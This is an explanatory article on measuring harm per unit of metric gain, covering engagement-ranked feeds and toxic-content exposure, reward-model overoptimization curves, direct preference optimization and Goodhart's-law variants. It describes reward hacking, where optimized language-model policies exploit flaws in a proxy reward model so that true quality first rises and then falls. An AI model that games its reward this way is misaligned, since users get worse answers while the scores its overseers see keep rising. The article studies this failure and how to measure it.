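# Measuring how much harm is bought per unit of metric gain during optimization

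## What it means for a metric gain to cost harm

A harm-per-gain ratio is the amount of some measured bad effect that comes with each unit of improvement in a metric, much as a car's emissions are measured in grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. People who build recommender systems and language models spend much of their effort raising metrics, such as the minutes users spend on a feed or the score an automatic judge gives a chatbot's answers. Other things change while the metric rises, and some of them get worse.

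*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) measures how engagement-based ranking affects both time spent on an app and exposure to toxic posts. It studies a TikTok-like app in India with about 200 million users, which orders each person's feed by predicting which posts will make them watch, share and stay. Starting in February 2023, the company replaced this feed with a random selection of posts for about 2 million users. The main comparison covers 231,814 active Hindi-language users over the first month. Those who kept the ranked feed viewed an average of 246.7 posts each. Of these, 18.8 were toxic, meaning that Perspective, a Google classifier for abusive text, scored them above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with the random feed viewed 35.5 fewer posts on average, including 5.0 fewer toxic ones. They also spent 35% less time on the app, a drop of about two and a half hours from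 nearly seven hours a month.

App usage is the *proxy objective* here, the measurable quantity that the ranking algorithm maximizes in place of the *true objective*, which is what someone actually wants. The true objective differs between the company, which wants revenue and returning users, and the users, who want posts they will be glad to have seen. The random feed is the *baseline*. The *gain* is the rise in the proxy over that baseline, 35.5 posts viewed per user per month, and the *harm* is a bad effect relative to the same baseline, 5.0 toxic posts viewed per user per month. Dividing harm by gain gives 0.14 toxic posts per extra post viewed, or 14 in every hundred. About 6.5 in every hundred posts viewed in the random feed were toxic, so the extra usage came with toxic posts at roughly twice the baseline rate. Each toxic post viewed also raised the proxy, because it counted as a post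 viewed.

The choice of baseline affects both the size and the direction of the measured change. Those 5.0 toxic posts are 27% fewer than in the ranked feed, the figure Kalra gives, but 36% more than in the random feed. Many other studies use a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, though that label is applied loosely. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms have kept some users on "chronological" feeds for months or years, and those users spend substantially less time on the platform. But these feeds typically retain some quality filters and diversity rules, and the ranked feeds they are compared with use many signals besides predicted engagement. The comparison therefore measures the difference between two particular products, and anyone who quotes a ratio from it should name both.

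### Shortfalls and side effects

Two different things go by the name of harm, and it is easy to run them together.

A shortfall is a loss in the thing the proxy stands for. Twitter's ranking algorithm treated retweets, replies and lingering as signs that a user wanted to see a tweet. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 people about the first ten tweets in their ranked feeds and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. For each tweet, people said whether they wanted to see others like it. The ranked tweets did slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation here is the typical spread of answers about the most recent tweets). But the ranked political tweets did worse, by 0.18 standard deviations, so for political content, ranking by engagement gave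 people less of what engagement was supposed to indicate.

A side effect is damage to something that the proxy never represented. In the same audit, political tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the opposing political side. Retweets were never meant to measure hostility between parties, so it could have risen even if they had been a perfect guide to each user's wishes. The Indian experiment comes close to this situation. The users who had seen the most toxic content beforehand also cut their viewing most when the ranking stopped, by 23%, so the algorithm had apparently been serving them what they liked. The harm fell at least partly on other people, including the Muslim minority that many of the posts attacked.

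*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes a similar distinction between "negative side effects" and "reward hacking", in which a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the designer's intent. Reward hacking is one cause of a shortfall, but a shortfall can also occur without any trickery, as when people reply to tweets they would rather not have seen.

Whether a harm counts as a shortfall in the true objective or as a side effect depends on how broadly one defines that objective. If it includes what the public wants, hostility between parties is a shortfall rather than a side effect. The distinction affects how the ratio can be used. A shortfall has a natural stopping point, where the true objective peaks. A side effect is measured in different units from the metric, such as hostile posts and minutes, so it has no stopping point until somebody decides how many minutes a hostile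 post is worth. Some effects also require a judgment about whether they are harms. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving users at random from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks increased engagement and shifted political opinion toward more conservative positions. People will disagree about whether to count that shift as a harm, and no ratio can settle the question.

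### Average, marginal and relative rates

Write P for the value of the proxy and H for the measured level of the bad effect, with P₀ and H₀ for their values at the baseline. The *average rate* is the total harm over the total gain:

(H − H₀) / (P − P₀)

The *marginal rate*, dH/dP, is the harm that the next small gain adds. In practice, one estimates it by dividing the change in H by the change in P between neighbouring measurements, which makes it noisier than the average rate. The *relative rate*, which economists would call an elasticity, is the percentage change in harm divided by the percentage change in the proxy. It equals the average rate multiplied by P₀/H₀, so unlike the average rate, it depends on the ratio of the starting levels.

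Which of two systems comes out worse can depend on which of the three is used. In an invented example, two feeds go through the same three rounds of tuning, and each round adds ten minutes of weekly use.

| Point | Minutes per user per week (both feeds) | Hostile posts seen per user per week, feed A | Hostile posts seen per user per week, feed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 10 | 45 |
| Round 1 | 110 | 11 | 49 |
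| Round 2 | 120 | 12 | 52 |
| Round 3 | 130 | 16 | 54 |

By the end, both feeds have gained 30 minutes, but feed A has added 6 hostile posts and feed B has added 9. A has the lower average rate, at 0.20 hostile posts per minute against 0.30 for B. Over the last ten minutes gained, however, A added 4 hostile posts and B added 2, so B has the lower marginal rate, at 0.20 against 0.40. B also has the lower relative rate. Minutes rose 30% in both feeds, while hostile posts rose 60% in A and 20% in B, so hostile posts rose 2.0% per 1% gain in minutes in A and 0.67% in B. B's relative rate is low because it started with so many hostile posts that nine more are a small percentage increase, not because of its last round.

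Which rate to use depends on the decision. The average rate is suited to deciding whether to launch the tuned feed in place of the baseline, and the marginal rate to deciding whether to run a fourth round. The relative rate makes it easier to compare platforms that count different things, but it makes systems that were already bad at the start look better. None of these rates includes the level of harm. Users of feed B see 54 hostile posts a week and users of feed A see 16, and a fixed limit of 50 would have stopped B at round 2 regardless of its rates.

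Relative rates also depend on the choice of proxy. Compared with the random feed, ranking in the Indian experiment raised toxic views by 36% and total views by 17%, or about 2.2 percent of harm per percent of gain. If usage is measured in time instead, the gain is about 54% and the relative rate drops to roughly 0.7. Toxic views grew faster than total views but more slowly than time spent, so advocates on either side could quote a correct figure.

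### Flat, rising and falling curves

On a graph with gain on the horizontal axis and harm on the vertical axis, the average rate at any point is the slope of the straight line from the baseline to that point, and the marginal rate is the slope of the curve there. Where the curve is flat, further gain adds no measured harm. Where it rises, each gain adds harm, and the harm added per unit of gain increases if the curve bends upward. Where it falls, the change improves the metric and reduces the measured harm.

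All of these can occur in one system. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on when proxies fail, uses the story of a Soviet factory whose managers are judged by the number of nails it makes. More machines produce more nails without changing their size or strength, so the curve is flat. Smaller moulds also produce more nails. If the nails were too large to be useful, shrinking the moulds improves them as well, and the curve falls. Once the size is about right, each further reduction produces more nails but worse ones, and the curve rises. The essay argues that most working systems are already near this last condition, because people make improvements that have no downside as soon as they notice them. Only trade-offs remain, so no measure can improve unless another gets worse. Economists call this state Pareto optimal.

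*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a small model of a content feed in which each further unit of metric gain does more harm than the last. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is finite, the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. The proxy metric counts only revenue and engagement quality.

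In these formulas, if revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the proxy is 2 and true utility is 16. If optimization then brings all four to 5, the proxy gains 8, diversity and well-being lose 4 in total, and true utility rises to 20, the most that the limit on attention allows. Pushing the proxy to its maximum of about 14.1 reduces diversity and well-being to zero (taking zero as their floor). This last gain of 4.1 comes with a loss of 10, and true utility falls to 14.1, lower than at the start. Along this path, the marginal loss per unit of proxy gain equals the level of a counted attribute divided by the level of a neglected one. It begins at 1/7, passes 1 where true utility peaks, and grows without limit toward the end. The average loss per unit of gain over the whole path is only about 1.15, so someone watching only the average would notice the problem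 very late.

Real feeds provide some evidence of falling curves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment by William Brady and colleagues with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky, around the 2024 US election. One group had an engagement-based feed. Another had a feed that gave less weight to very prolific posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones. The second group saw less toxic content than the first and, after the election, reported enjoying the platform more. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady suggests that the trade-off between engagement and divisive content "may be overstated".

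The claim is right about the redesign, though enjoyment in a survey is not the quantity that engagement-based feeds maximize. It is also consistent with the large loss of usage in India. Kalra studied removing personalization altogether, whereas Brady's group kept a ranked feed and changed whose posts it favoured. Each way of changing a feed has its own curve of engagement against toxicity, and a falling curve means that the feed was not yet Pareto optimal.

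### Goodhart's law and reward models

These examples are instances of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law and uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

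Goodhart's law is a weaker claim than people often think. When the relationship between a proxy and its goal collapses, a higher proxy no longer indicates more of the goal, but the goal need not have got worse. *Constructing Goodhart* repeats the point that when a proxy equals the true objective plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, pushing the proxy as high as possible is still the best policy. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. As such errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, strong optimization becomes first useless and then harmful. Side effects can also grow while the proxy remains an excellent guide to its goal. Goodhart's law is therefore a good reason to measure the ratio of harm to metric gain, but it can't be used to calculate that ratio.

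With language models, the proxy is often a score from another model, because people need time to check whether an answer is helpful or factually accurate. For its work on GPT-3, an early large language model, OpenAI trained a reward model, which learns from people's judgments to predict which answers they would prefer, and used its predictions as the proxy objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it over-optimization when pursuing the score causes the true objective "to get better, then get worse".

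A reward model is a proxy for the judgments of the people who compared the answers, and those judgments are themselves a proxy for what users need. OpenAI acknowledges that human preferences can fail to capture what matters. A researcher who measures harm as a loss of the raters' approval will therefore miss any fault the raters did not notice.

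## How reward-model overoptimization curves are measured

A reward model's score usually keeps rising for as long as developers train a language model against it. Finding the point where the answers stop improving requires judging them repeatedly during training. Human judging is expensive because neighbouring points differ only slightly, so each one needs many comparisons. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second, larger reward model instead of people. Much of the later work on overoptimization uses their set-up or equations.

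### The gold-model experiment

The stand-in is the *gold reward model*, which has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and was trained on human comparisons in OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues treated its score as the truth within the experiment. They had a language model write pairs of answers to the same instructions, and always marked the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters, called the *policy* in reinforcement learning, against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores.

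The proxy is deliberately smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture, and that using a small proxy for a large gold model imitates this limitation.

Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the baseline, the policy before optimization, averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. They also rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's confidence in its comparisons, so that both scores can be plotted on the same axis.

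One of the two optimization methods in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" is best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The paper shows how the selected answer to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", changes as n rises, using a proxy with 12 million parameters. At n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a passage about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. Scores on single questions are this erratic, and the curves become smooth only after averaging over many questions.

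### Distance from the starting model

The horizontal axis of the curves shows how much optimization has taken place. Gao and colleagues measure this as the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For answers sampled from the optimized policy, it is the average logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under that policy to its probability under the initial one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

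Best-of-n has a formula for this distance, and the derivation is short. Rank every answer the initial policy could give by its proxy score, and write u for an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere, so its density is 1. The best of n samples lands at or below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n answers. That equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. Hence

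KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 1,000 answers is 5.9 nats from the initial policy and the best of 60,000 is 10.0 nats away, so the distance grows very slowly with the number of samples.

Gao and colleagues took the formula from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, and researchers treated it as exact for several years. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes a continuous ranking, in which no answer appears twice. Suppose a model can give only two answers, each half the time. At most, best-of-n can always give the better one, so the true distance never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact if every possible answer has a probability far below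 1/n². At n = 60,000, that means far below one in 3.6 billion. A paragraph is easily that improbable, but a short answer such as "A sponge" may not be. The formula can therefore place a point too far to the right when answers are short.

The vertical axis has its own difficulty. The obvious way to estimate the gold score of best-of-n is to run it many times and average, but each run uses up n answers to produce one reading. Gao and colleagues used a cheaper estimator from *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's work on a question-answering model that searches the web. It draws N answers once, sorts them by proxy score, and considers every possible group of n among them. With four answers and n = 2 there are six pairs. The lowest-ranked answer wins none of them, the next wins one, the next two and the top answer three, so their gold scores get weights of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. In general, the answer ranked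 i-th from the bottom gets the weight

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The estimate is unbiased because each group is a fair run of best-of-n, and an average of fair runs is still fair. The same N answers serve for every n up to N. As n approaches N, though, nearly all the weight falls on a few top answers, so the right-hand end of the curve is the noisiest part for any one question.

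### Two fitted curves

The second optimization method is reinforcement learning with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. No formula gives the distance in this case, so the researchers have to measure it.

For both methods the gold score first rises and later falls. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gold score relative to the initial policy. They found that one equation fits each method:

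- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the true score rises at first, and b sets how fast those gains diminish. Both must be fitted separately for each method and each proxy.

The true score peaks where the slope of its curve reaches zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b), the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The best-of-n curve falls back to the baseline at twice its peak distance, and the reinforcement-learning curve at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

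Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the form predicted the new scores well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose the form, although the large increase in n extended the range of d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement-learning form has had a weaker test, because they chose it after seeing the whole range of data, then fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light optimization. The alternatives they tried with a finite slope there either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

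The curve changes regularly with the size of the proxy. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit every size, and only *b* fell as the proxy grew. A developer can use these trends to estimate the peak for an untrained proxy. More preference data also raised the true scores, but the trend was less regular.

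"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size mattered less than expected. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Developers commonly keep a policy near its starting point by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, this penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so the proxy overstated the true gain by more. The penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

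### From the curve to an exchange rate

These curves relate the true score to distance, but a harm-per-gain ratio divides by the gain in the proxy, so calculating it also requires the proxy's own curve. For example, suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-n form, and that the proxy score rises one unit for each unit of d (these numbers are invented). At distance d, the proxy has gained d and the true score has gained d − 0.2d². The shortfall, which is the proxy gain minus the true gain, is 0.2d². Dividing the shortfall by the proxy gain gives an average rate of 0.2d. Differentiating the shortfall with respect to the proxy gain gives a marginal rate of 0.4d, which is twice the average at every distance in this example.

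| Best of n | KL (nats) | d, also the proxy gain | True gain | Average shortfall per unit of proxy gain | Marginal shortfall per unit of proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.63 | 1.27 |

The true score peaks at d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400, where the marginal rate reaches 1. Beyond that point, each additional unit of proxy gain adds more than one unit of shortfall. The average rate at the peak is only 0.5, which looks tolerable because half of the reported improvement is real. The average reaches 1 only at d = 5, when the true gain has fallen to zero, and best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to get there. The best of 60,000 answers has about the same true score as the best of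 64, although its proxy score is 1.4 units higher.

The shortfall here is the gap between the proxy's gain and the true score's gain. Counting only an actual loss in the true score means subtracting 1 from every rate in the table. The marginal rate then starts at −1, because early on each unit of proxy gain brings a full unit of true improvement. It reaches 0 at the peak and turns positive afterwards. Both conventions describe the same curve, but a marginal rate of 0.3 means the true score is still rising under the first and falling under the second, so the convention has to be reported with the rate.

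The example favors the proxy by setting a equal to the proxy's slope, which makes the proxy exactly right at the start. With a = 0.8, the proxy would overstate each unit of gain by 0.2 from the first sample onward, and the peak would come earlier, at d = 2.

Under the reinforcement-learning form, with a = 1 and the same straight-line proxy, the average rate is b·log d and the marginal rate is b·log d + b. The marginal rate therefore exceeds the average by a fixed b, rather than being double it as in best-of-n. If b is small, the average is already close to 1 when the true score peaks, so it is a far better warning than in best-of-n. However, coefficients do not carry over between the two forms. Using a = 1 and b = 0.2 would put the reinforcement-learning peak near 3,000 nats.

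Treating the proxy score as a straight line is a simplification. Gao and colleagues also tried to fit the proxy scores but found no satisfactory fit. In best-of-n the scores bend slightly below a straight line, and for both methods the fits underestimated the proxy score at larger distances. The simplification doesn't affect the location of the peak, which depends only on the gold score, but it does change the rates on either side. With real measurements, one can skip the line and divide the change in shortfall between two values of n by the change in proxy score.

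That division assumes that the two scores are in the same units. If they are not, the size of the shortfall means little, but the sign of the change in the true score per unit of proxy gain is still informative. It changes from positive to negative when the true score peaks.

### Comparing one method of optimization with another

KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the damage done by best-of-n and reinforcement learning because, as OpenAI wrote in its own account of the mathematics, "not all nats are equal". In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the true score and to ruin it, so plotting the two methods on one KL axis makes reinforcement learning look slow and safe. Best-of-n only selects among answers that the initial policy already gives, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement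 learning modifies the policy repeatedly, each time starting from the last version, and without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of those modifications add KL divergence by changing features of the answers that affect neither reward model's score. A small, well-aimed change, however, can transform the policy's behavior within a few nats.

Plotting the gold score against the proxy score avoids the problem, because both methods optimize the proxy score. The plot also shows the exchange rate directly, since its slope is the gain in gold score per unit of proxy gain. On these axes, Gao and colleagues' two methods look much more alike. Reinforcement learning starts with a somewhat larger gap between proxy and gold scores, and later reaches a higher peak gold score.

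Human judgments support the same conclusion. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers found best-of-n and PPO summaries similar in quality when their average reward was equal, even though the PPO policies had moved further from the starting model. Choosing the best of 512 summaries gave a distribution 5.2 nats from the starting model, while one heavily optimized PPO policy was 250 nats from it.

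This comparison only works between methods that optimize the same proxy. Two reward models can score the same answer on quite different scales, which makes their units of gain incomparable.

### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and use a direct alignment algorithm, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO). These algorithms train the language model on the preference pairs, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. Because there is no proxy score to exploit, one might hope that they avoid overoptimization.

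Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these algorithms also overoptimize. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which penalize wrong rankings differently. They tried each method with seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model near its starting point. They measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, this win rate rose and then fell. With looser constraints, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

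Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning equation fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n equation, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning equation. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but give little evidence for choosing between the two equations.

The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest overoptimized much less, and hardly at all under IPO. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that policy size makes little difference. A plausible explanation is that in direct alignment the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy.

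Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference pairs constrain the model. Suppose there are three possible answers and two recorded judgments, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. A model that gives each of these two answers half the time fully satisfies DPO's training objective. So does a model that always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. With real text, almost every possible answer is unjudged, like the third.

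A ratio of harm to gain is hard to calculate for these algorithms because the curve has a true score and a distance, but no proxy score to divide by. Training loss and the model's accuracy at ranking the preference pairs are poor substitutes, since Rafailov and colleagues found that both had almost no relationship with win rates among models of the same size. *RePO* (2025) replaces the KL divergence with the margin by which the model separates preferred from rejected answers during training, and reports that the same equation fits win rates on two standard tests of chat models. Training increases this margin, so it is closer to a gain than a distance is, but the value of one unit will differ from run to run.

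### Human judges and newer models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* also reported the hump, with paid human labelers, two years before the gold-model experiment. The labelers compared reference summaries with summaries from several PPO policies, each optimized to a different degree. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

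*AlpacaFarm* (2023) shows that the choice of judge can change the shape of the curve. When human crowdworkers supplied both the training comparisons and the final verdicts, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both, win rates did not fall, and sampling the best of 1,024 answers scored much better than it did with human judges. That prompt agreed with the human majority more often than the study's standard simulated judges did, but it lacked human inconsistency. A single human verdict differed from the majority about 35% of the time, and a single GPT-4 verdict about 10%. The suggested explanation is that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. Gao and colleagues' labels were perfectly consistent, because the answer with the higher gold score always won, so their curves may peak later than curves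 from the same number of human comparisons would.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi later repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They ran it four times in succession, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers and retraining the proxy. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, however they combined the data, reward models and starting policies. For most methods, the improvements tailed off after three rounds. Their models were small, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 410 million.

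Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a larger judge, a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and used the same KL formula and estimator as Gao and colleagues. They tested an equation for how the height of the peak depends on the number of preference comparisons, so their close fits do not directly test the two original curves. They leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

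The most informative recent replication, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), departs further from the original by studying reward models that give their verdict in words, some after writing out their reasoning and some directly. It used judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train policies to write stories, and a gold judge of 32 billion parameters rated the results in Elo points, the scale used for chess players. In one run with a trained reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy climbed to 803 points and then fell to 501 by the last step. A policy trained with the same judge before the judge had any specialized training finished at 542. Training the judge raised the policy's peak score and made it more important to stop there, but a comparison of only the final policies would suggest that it had done harm.

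A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is easier to measure than the curve, but it does not show what will happen once optimization pushes a policy toward answers the judge overrates. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, but Raychev and colleagues found cases where the less accurate judge did better. When they tested one judge at several stages of its training, the version that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of held-out story pairs produced a better policy than the later version, which agreed on 82.3%. Reasoning judges were also more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but judges that answered directly led to the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

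Their Elo ratings cannot be used to calculate the exchange rate described above, because they fitted the proxy's and the gold judge's ratings separately, so a hundred points on one scale need not equal a hundred on the other.

### What a gold model cannot measure

A gold model gives each answer a single score, so it can measure harm only as a loss of the quality that score represents. If optimization also makes answers more flattering, more hostile or less varied, the gold score will reflect these changes only to the extent that the gold model penalizes them.

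Raychev and colleagues found that in one of their settings, with a policy and a judge of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories written at the peak began with the same opening line. The gold judge compares only two stories at a time, so this loss of variety did not lower the policy's score. A rising win rate also does not reveal whether answers have become too long. In *AlpacaFarm*, answers averaged 278 characters before optimization and 570 when the proxy picked the best of 16, and both the crowdworkers and the simulated judges tended to prefer longer answers. Whether the extra length is a harm depends on the reader.

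The gold model can also misjudge quality, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their experiment. They also note that reward models may be more similar to one another than to a person. If the proxy and the gold model share a weakness, such as a bias toward confident wording, optimization can exploit it and raise both scores together, making the measured shortfall too small. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. When they had a different, larger model compare the best policies from direct and reasoning judges, it chose the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

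Side effects have to be measured separately from the gain, but they don't necessarily need a new experiment, because the best-of-n estimator works for any property of an answer that someone can score. Once the N answers are sorted by proxy score, a researcher can replace the gold score with the number of false claims or a hostility rating and apply the same weights. This gives a curve of that side effect against n, with the same samples and baseline as the gain.

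## Why each further gain costs more

The true-score curves in the gold-model experiment rise, flatten and fall, but fitting an equation to them does not explain their shape. Manheim and Garrabrant name four ways optimization can make a proxy diverge from its goal. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors in the proxy. In the extremal variant, optimization reaches unusual states where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. In the adversarial variant, other agents exploit the proxy for their own ends. These variants affect the marginal rate differently, and the regressional variant, in its simplest form, doesn't make it rise at all.

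### Selection on noise

Suppose that every answer has a true quality X and that its proxy score s is X plus an independent error Z. A high-scoring answer will probably have both good quality and a flattering error. If X and Z are normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the slope of the regression line of quality on proxy score, which is the share of each proxy gain that is real. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error a standard deviation of 0.5, the share is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Each extra point of proxy score then brings 0.8 points of quality and 0.2 points of shortfall, however many points came before it. The share is positive whenever quality varies, so quality never falls as the proxy score rises. Normal noise can therefore explain why a proxy exaggerates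 gains, but not why a curve of quality against proxy score would bend.

With other distributions, the share of the gain that is real can change as optimization continues. Even so, independent error cannot push average quality below the baseline as long as the optimizer favors higher-scoring answers. Of two answers with the same error, the better one always scores higher, so the optimizer cannot systematically select worse answers, even if it selects some answers for their errors.

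### Rare, very large errors

How much true value optimization gains depends on how quickly large errors in the proxy become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers an optimizer that keeps only outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold, where the error is independent of true value. It proves that if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the kept outcomes grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than true value, that average returns to its level before selection.

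Two normal variables are most likely to have a high total when both are moderately high, whereas heavy-tailed variables usually have a high total because one of them is extreme. In an invented example that imitates the heavy-tailed case, true quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact except for one answer in a thousand, which it overrates by 100 points.

| Lowest proxy score kept | Share of kept answers that are overrated | Average true quality of kept answers |
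|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |

Fewer good answers pass as the threshold rises, but all the overrated ones still do. Kwa and colleagues call the return to the baseline "catastrophic Goodhart". The name overstates the damage, since the result is only as bad as not optimizing.

A limit on KL divergence does not prevent this. If the chance of a reward above x is x⁻³ for x above 1, rewards above 10,000 occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers gains about 15 units of average reward while moving only 0.02 nats from the starting model. Picking the higher-reward answer of two moves the policy about ten times as far. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves arbitrarily large average reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence. If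 true utility is light-tailed, such a policy barely changes it.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best string in 1% of its answers would move more than 13 nats from the starting model and gain only about 0.02 units of reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out one that raises reward as much with less movement from the starting model.

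Light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality should prevent overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

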